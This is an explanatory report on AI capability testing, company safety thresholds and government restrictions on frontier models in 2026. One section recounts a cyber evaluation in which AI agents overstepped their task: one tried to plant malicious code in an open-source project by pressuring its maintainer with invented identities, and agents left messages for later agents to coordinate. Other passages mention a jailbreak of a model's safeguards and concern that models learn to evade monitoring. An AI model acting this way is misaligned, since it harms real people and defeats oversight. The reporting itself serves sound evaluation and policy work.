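Benchmark scores and risk can be only loosely connected, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person who intends harm has a 5% chance of getting the materials, a 2% chance of doing the laboratory work properly when the advice is right, and a 50% chance of avoiding detection. If the model's advice is right 60% of the time, the chance of success is 0.03% (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.60). A model whose advice is right 90% of the time raises it to 0.045%. But a model whose advice is still right 60% of the time, and which is much better at coaching a beginner,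 might raise the chance of doing the laboratory work properly from 2% to 6%. The chance of success would then triple to 0.09%, with no change in the benchmark score.

In reality, the steps affect one another, and nobody knows the true percentages. But the example shows why a score can rise more than the risk does, and why the risk can change while the score stays flat. Evaluators can make scores reflect risk more closely by running trials that include people and physical work. No test of a model can measure intent or the chance of detection, so estimating those is a job for police and intelligence agencies.

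### The July 2026 incident

Capability tests can cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and had run seven models a total of 122 times. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which was common practice.

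On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all related runs within an hour. In 10 of the 122 runs, they found 19 actions that went beyond the task. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

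AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no legitimate way to do so. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to stay off the wider internet or to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they did not break out of the sandbox.

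The incident is strong evidence that a model can behave this way, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how often. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, a tester who ran it ten times would have had about a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The runs also weren't independent, so standard errors calculated in the usual way would be too small. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

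AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, and its initial analysis of how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test gave mixed results. This matters because an agent that knowingly targets real people is more worrying than one that thinks they are part of the test.

### How testing has changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made three changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing. Its staff now have to justify giving a model internet access, which had been the default in cyber tests. They monitor runs live so they can block an action before it reaches anyone. They also design each test assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and check that the intended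 solution works.

Because these changes restrict internet access, a model may perform worse in tests than it would for a real attacker, who can use the whole internet. AISI hopes that finer controls will keep the tests realistic. Until AISI shows how much the changes affect scores, comparisons between cyber results from before and after them need some caution.

AISI now also tests for the behaviour itself. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

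After the four incidents with Claude, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The check is useful, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by Claude models.

In October, US federal agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on securing the environments where developers test models. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the most detailed federal guidance on the subject so far.

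Testers have also begun to agree on common methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guidance from a network of institutes in ten jurisdictions, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. Shared methods would make results from different countries easier to compare, but a weakness in those methods would affect all the results.

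AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. AISI's main concern is that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. It wants to develop better practices with companies rather than impose requirements, and these practices could later inform formal standards.

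Much of the outside testing so far has taken place shortly before release, which is too late for risks that appear during development. METR similarly concluded from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out whether training is teaching models to evade monitoring.

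## The capability thresholds that companies set

Developers have to use measurements that may contain any of these errors to decide whether to release a model. Many have published rules for such decisions in advance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had a frontier safety framework by December 2025. A framework sets out how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

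### The if-then form

A threshold only affects what a company does if it comes with a test and a response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an audit by SaferAI, describes the ideal threshold as a pair of measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator has to reach its own set value. If the company can't meet that requirement, it pauses development or release until it can.

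For example, suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, had written this rule before testing: if Heron comes within ten points of the experts on troubleshooting, or beats them, outside testers must spend 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and fail to find one before the model goes on sale. Heron scored 57% and the experts 45%, so the rule applies. If the testers find a jailbreak after 30 hours, the developer must delay the release and improve the safeguards. Anyone who knows the rule, the scores and the jailbreak result can tell what the developer should do and whether it does it.

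A company needs to justify the numbers in such a rule. Stelling and colleagues want it to first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then show why meeting the rule keeps the risk below that level. They also want a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Heron's ten-point allowance is a safety margin, but the example gives no reason for choosing 100 hours.

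### Three companies' thresholds

Real thresholds are much less exact. The table paraphrases the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. The other two companies' thresholds come from the versions of their frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

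| Company | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2: can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | None |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human help | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: attacks many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help |
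| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale |

Each threshold describes what somebody could do with the model and sets no test score, so the company has to judge whether its evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold. The wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra beat, counts as well defended when nobody was watching it for intruders.

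The baselines are more precise. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what people could get from the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a company can't conclude that its model is below the threshold merely because a rival's model already gives the same help. This helps guard against a series of small increases in risk, each defended on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from existing models.

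Once a model crosses a threshold, all three companies plan stronger safeguards and better protection against theft of the weights. OpenAI won't release a model at its High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development as well.

Company insiders mostly make the decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models behind the thresholds, but company leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants that power removed, and also found it unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit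 Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is the most surprising entry in the table, because METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the company's 2025 policy covered. The current policy addresses catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and a cyberattack may not be severe enough to qualify. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz understands this argument but finds the omission odd, because he thinks the company has to deal with cyber risks in practice.

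Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, although its policy contained no cyber threshold that would have required this. A company can therefore act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no rule to check its decision against.

### Yellow and red lines

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in July 2025, uses a different design, with two lines for each kind of risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. The red line marks a level of risk that nobody should tolerate, and crossing it should lead the developer to suspend development or release. To place a model, assessors consider what it can do, where people will use it, and who might misuse it. The framework is a template, so each developer that adopts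 it makes the decision for its own models.

The laboratory then tested leading models from several countries against the lines. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. These results predate every model from late 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of where current models stand, especially in cyber.

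An early-warning threshold gives a company steps to take before the worst case arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI get some of this benefit from having two biology levels each. But few Chinese developers seem to have publicly adopted the template. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no safety framework of their own.

### How Anthropic applied its lower biology threshold

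When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company's lower biology threshold was nearly the same as today's CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, Anthropic could release a model if the model's capabilities were far enough from the threshold. Otherwise, the company had to adopt a stronger set of safeguards, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model needed nothing stronger.

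Anthropic had shown that its earlier models were well short of the threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4. In one company trial, weapons-acquisition plans that people wrote with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as plans written with only the internet. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had.

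The new safeguards included classifiers against biological and chemical misuse, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and stronger protection of the weights. The decision may well have been early, given the null result of the trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4. But Anthropic didn't have that result in May, and a rule requiring proof of danger would have left the model with weaker safeguards until somebody produced it.

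The response had a gap that outsiders didn't know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biology classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the risk was probably lower than the headline suggests, and Anthropic disclosed the problem itself in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Even so, part of a safeguard that the company had publicly activated was missing for eleven months, and no capability test would have revealed it.

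### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has changed its higher biology threshold more than once. The version in force in 2025 covered a model that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold, saying the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about. The August risk report discusses the change.

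The new version, CB-2, concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop and use a novel weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Normally, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist.

This changed the question from whether a model helps such a team to whether it can replace a rare expert. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but stated that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding might have counted as crossing the threshold under the 2025 wording.

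The change is defensible because almost any good research tool gives an expert team some help, which makes a threshold based on help alone hard to apply. Replacing a scarce specialist is a more definite event, but it happens later, so a company that waits for it gets less warning. Mowshowitz objected to the narrower threshold.

Anthropic's next judgements were also close. It called the decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on earlier models. On 1 September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

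#### The November judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had teams use the model on hard research problems for up to 16 hours. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the main results from the system card:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
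| Participants who called the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any team's report so far | 3 out of 10 |

This evidence is mixed. The estimated time to reproduce the work rose by 79% in less than two months, to 15 working days, which is more than seven times the two days the teams had. Yet no team produced a plan that graders thought likely to work. The model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Such judgement is a large part of what a leading specialist contributes, and CB-2 concerns replacing one, so Anthropic had good grounds for concluding that Mythos 5.2 did not cross that threshold.

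Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but criticises how Anthropic reached it. He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen somewhat, and then makes a judgement without having said what number would be high enough. He expects that a later model will bring a step change, or that somebody will find a way round the weaknesses that limit these models, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

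His worry is plausible because better tools, or a partner with good scientific judgement, might make up for the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. If so, a model could cross the threshold months after its release without any change to the model. Anthropic's tests would probably detect a large improvement in a new model, but only if the company repeated them with the methods people had discovered since.

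Repeating the tests is slow because most of the work needs people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September judgement, criticises the reliance on tests that need so much human work. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of was from May, three Anthropic model releases earlier.

A single end point may also make it easy for a company to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it, because the company can point to any missing skill as a reason the model can't yet replace an expert. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, from gentic.news, suggests this problem and proposes intermediate warning levels. A yellow line for novel weapons would be one such level, and Mythos 5 might already have crossed it.

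#### What a crossing would have changed

The November judgement had less practical effect than this suggests. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more biology uses, and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. It had already applied expanded biology safeguards to Claude Fable 5 in June without declaring the threshold crossed. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, also has strong biology safeguards, and only organisations that pass a check can use the more permissive Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

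A mistaken "not crossed" would therefore do less harm than under the earlier safeguards. But precautions that go beyond a company's rules are easier to loosen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced in August that the company had narrowed these precautions, which cut the number of biology requests that triggered them by about 85%. The change may have been right, since many of those requests probably came from legitimate researchers, but outsiders could not tell from any threshold how far the company could loosen the precautions.

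### What the audits found

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from any framework for each criterion would score 51%.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
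|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The last row includes thresholds, and even the combined best practices score only 28% there. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. According to METR, only two of the twelve companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

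A company that sets a precise numerical threshold can still exceed it without breaking any rule if it hasn't specified what it will do when a model crosses it. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which made its thresholds effectively non-binding.

In the SaferAI audit, Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, but not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. The scoring required judgement, although they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. They read frameworks from 2025 or earlier, so Anthropic's 34% is not a score for its current policy.

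The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for safety frameworks cover a newer period and a different set of companies. Anthropic again ranked first with a B−, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

### Weaker pledges to pause

The institute's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

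Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its 2024 policy kept an earlier commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company replaced that commitment with two sets of measures: those it plans to carry out regardless of what others do, and more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. For CB-2, the industry-wide recommendation includes security strong enough to withstand most operations by leading state hackers, a standard Anthropic doesn't promise to meet unilaterally.

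The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay, but only under certain conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Both commitments apply only to models that could automate AI research, so neither would require a pause for a model that crossed CB-1 or CB-2 but lacked that ability. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

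Anthropic gives a collective-action argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and won't stop. But the same argument gives every company a reason to wait for the others to stop first, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

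The staff member who led the rewrite gives other reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Readers had come to believe that Anthropic was committing to pause unilaterally, and the writer accepts that the company was responsible for this impression. The writer also says that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Stating clearly that no firm pledge exists is more honest than making a pledge the company doesn't expect to keep, but it gives outsiders less to rely on.

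### The case for flexible thresholds, and the reply

Companies say they keep thresholds flexible mainly because the science is immature. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic dropped tests specified in advance, arguing that they may miss new risks or warn of danger too early, and that the most accurate tests change often. Microsoft gives a similar reason for using qualitative thresholds.

Fixed rules can also lead to worse testing. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this pushed staff to test frequently instead of improving the tests. In 2024, it finished one round three days late because staff were improving their methods. It later extended the interval to six months.

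Critics reply that flexibility makes the frameworks hard to enforce. When a company writes that it "may consider" a pause, outsiders cannot predict what it will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better as internal tools than for holding companies to account. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its pause commitments and all the leading companies to adopt measurable thresholds. Enforceability matters more now that laws in California and the European Union refer to the frameworks.

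The audit scores support each side on a different question. Combined best practices score 28% on setting numerical risk thresholds, which suggests that nobody has a good method for it, so the companies' caution about numbers is at least partly justified. That caution is a much less convincing defence of weak governance, where combined best practices score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Most of the twelve frameworks earned nothing for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic's described a role like that of an executive responsible for risk, though a company can appoint such an executive without better science.

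A company could also address Mowshowitz's complaint without fixing its tests years in advance. Before each round of testing, it could register with an outside reviewer which results would count as crossing the threshold, then publish those criteria with the verdict. It could still change the tests for the next model, but it could no longer decide what the results meant after seeing them.

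## What governments have done when capabilities rose

Governments have also had to judge test results without first saying which results would be too high. In June 2026, the US government restricted the newest models of two companies within two weeks, and neither restriction was based on a published threshold.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the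 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

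If those tests are right, this jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, though it says CAISI also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government could still have had a reason to act, because only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and a bypass that unlocks routine work might lead to one that unlocks more. Officials did not publish the order or their reasons at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether this was why the government acted.

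On 26 June, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order, which had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, the risk that they would reach the wrong users. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick's letter reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to collaborate with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

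Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent and written into law. It argues that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. This is plausible, since the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak, which is far worse than a narrow one, in every system it tested up to late 2025.

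Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. Governments could refer to a shared scale when they act, but these companies would be writing the standard for their own products.

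### Export law applied to a chatbot

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never this broadly.

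Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern.

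Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power yet. The military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern a factual basis.

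An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order soon afterwards, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful, and other developers can't be sure they won't receive a similar one.

Just Security also found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Some observers suspected the government was targeting the company. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this less likely, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

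### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but at first released it to only about 20 partners, whom the government approved individually. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to delay the wider release so that the government could test the model's security, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected limits this severe.

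The published accounts mention no jailbreak or incident behind this request. DW attributes it to a general concern that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit software flaws that such models can find. The government used no legal power, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026).

The limits ended in early July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this, a White House official disputed that the government had given any clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. The official was formally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request because the government had forced its main competitor to withdraw its best product two weeks earlier.

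The government's choice of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol makes more sense as a reaction to how capable the models were, prompted by the Amazon report, than as a reaction to weak safeguards. In FAR.AI's July tests, both models' safeguards held up far better than those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, which may have helped a little.

### A framework that only participants can read

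The June executive order also told federal agencies to set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. An official said the framework for the process was complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House will withhold its AI framework from the public and share the details only with participating companies. According to The Next Web, the framework itself is not classified, but the government has classified the tests of cyber capability and the threshold that determines which models the process covers. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities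 and national security risks, that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and that it excludes open models.

The government may well have started this work because of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, though no published test result explains the decision. Anthropic says that by 30 June it had been working with officials on the approach for ten weeks. That puts the start around 21 April, two weeks after the company announced the model.

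Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because leaked questions would spoil the tests and a detailed list of worrying abilities could help an attacker. Gray Swan and SecureBio also hold back test items, but they publish their scoring methods and scores. The government could keep its questions secret while publishing how it defines a covered model, who decides, and what happens if a model does badly.

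*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes a process known only to a select group of companies. Without access to the framework, nobody outside the process can check whether two similar models got the same treatment, which was the main question about Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Companies that haven't joined can't plan for the process, and allied governments can't tell what an American review covers. The secrecy also makes it harder to answer Mingyan Liu's objection to the executive order, that one official both sets the standard and applies it.

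CAISI may also be publishing less. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials told CAISI in June to halt publication until the executive order was in effect. This is a weak source for an important claim. NIST has since reported CAISI's results for the Chinese model Kimi K3, so any halt was partial or temporary.

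The voluntary process leaves out open models, so it has no check on releases that nobody can reverse. The omission is understandable, because the leading open models come from Chinese developers who are unlikely to volunteer.

### What a delay costs defenders

OpenAI objected to the June process mainly because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The harm to defenders depends on how long they would otherwise have a closed model before open-weight models match its cyber abilities. If open-weight models catch up four to seven months after the closed model's release, and their developers don't slow down during a review, a 30-day wait takes away between about a seventh and a quarter of that time.

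A government can avoid most of this loss by letting defenders use the model during the review. The GPT-5.6 preview may have done this, depending on who the 20 or so partners were. The order against Anthropic, however, at first cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws. The first to regain access waited two weeks, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for others when the order ended. The organisations could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only Mythos 5's improvements over those models.

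Foreign defenders are in a weaker position than American ones. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's warning that the US restrictions showed how a foreign power could cut off access to key technologies.

The objection is therefore strong against a blanket suspension but much weaker against a short, staged release. It also depends on the model being safe enough to release, which the review is supposed to determine.

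### The cryptography findings

At the end of 2026, a discovery led to restrictions even though no model had crossed a preset threshold. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the main US lattice-based standards, and NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

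Other findings, still unpublished, concern cryptography already in use. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed these were separate from Anthropic's papers, and that the findings had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer encryption. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The two accounts could both be true, since the agency may have asked for more than the companies agreed to, but the reported request does not show that the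 research stopped.

None of the biology or cyber thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published mentions breaking encryption. The companies and the government had to improvise, and the companies say they did so before anyone outside could use the findings. It is uncertain how much time this gains. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories. Organisations may need years to replace their encryption, and restricting access will protect systems only briefly if other developers' models can make the same discoveries within months.

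### What the law requires in California and the European Union

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary 2025 Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to comply.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 calculations; the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 calculations |
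| Framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year | Under the Code, write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on each model | Publish by the time of release | Under the Code, send one to the AI Office, normally before release |
| Notice of serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The European Commission can demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

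In California, large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the law, SB 53, doesn't let the state stop a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that strict rules written too early may be the wrong ones, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and allows officials to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

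This should produce better evidence, but a company can comply fully with a framework whose thresholds are vague. SB 53 would also have contributed little to the decision about Fable 5, because a jailbreak that harmed nobody probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom presented an expert panel's recommendations, which include a way to halt dangerous releases. These proposals don't change the law.

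EU officials have much stronger powers and have been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Unlike the White House framework, the systemic-risk rules also cover open-weight models, but withdrawing such a model from the European market wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. A developer can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show another way that it follows the law. The Commission would then have to judge the developer's own methods, which makes it harder to compare that developer with the others.

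### The gaps in British powers

Britain has more government expertise in testing AI models than almost any other country, but very little law to support that work. In its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps and noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The institute has no guarantee that developers will give it access to a model before release, tell it about incidents, or act when they disagree with it about safety.

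The first of these problems, access, had already come up in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. Britain had no law that let it demand access to them.

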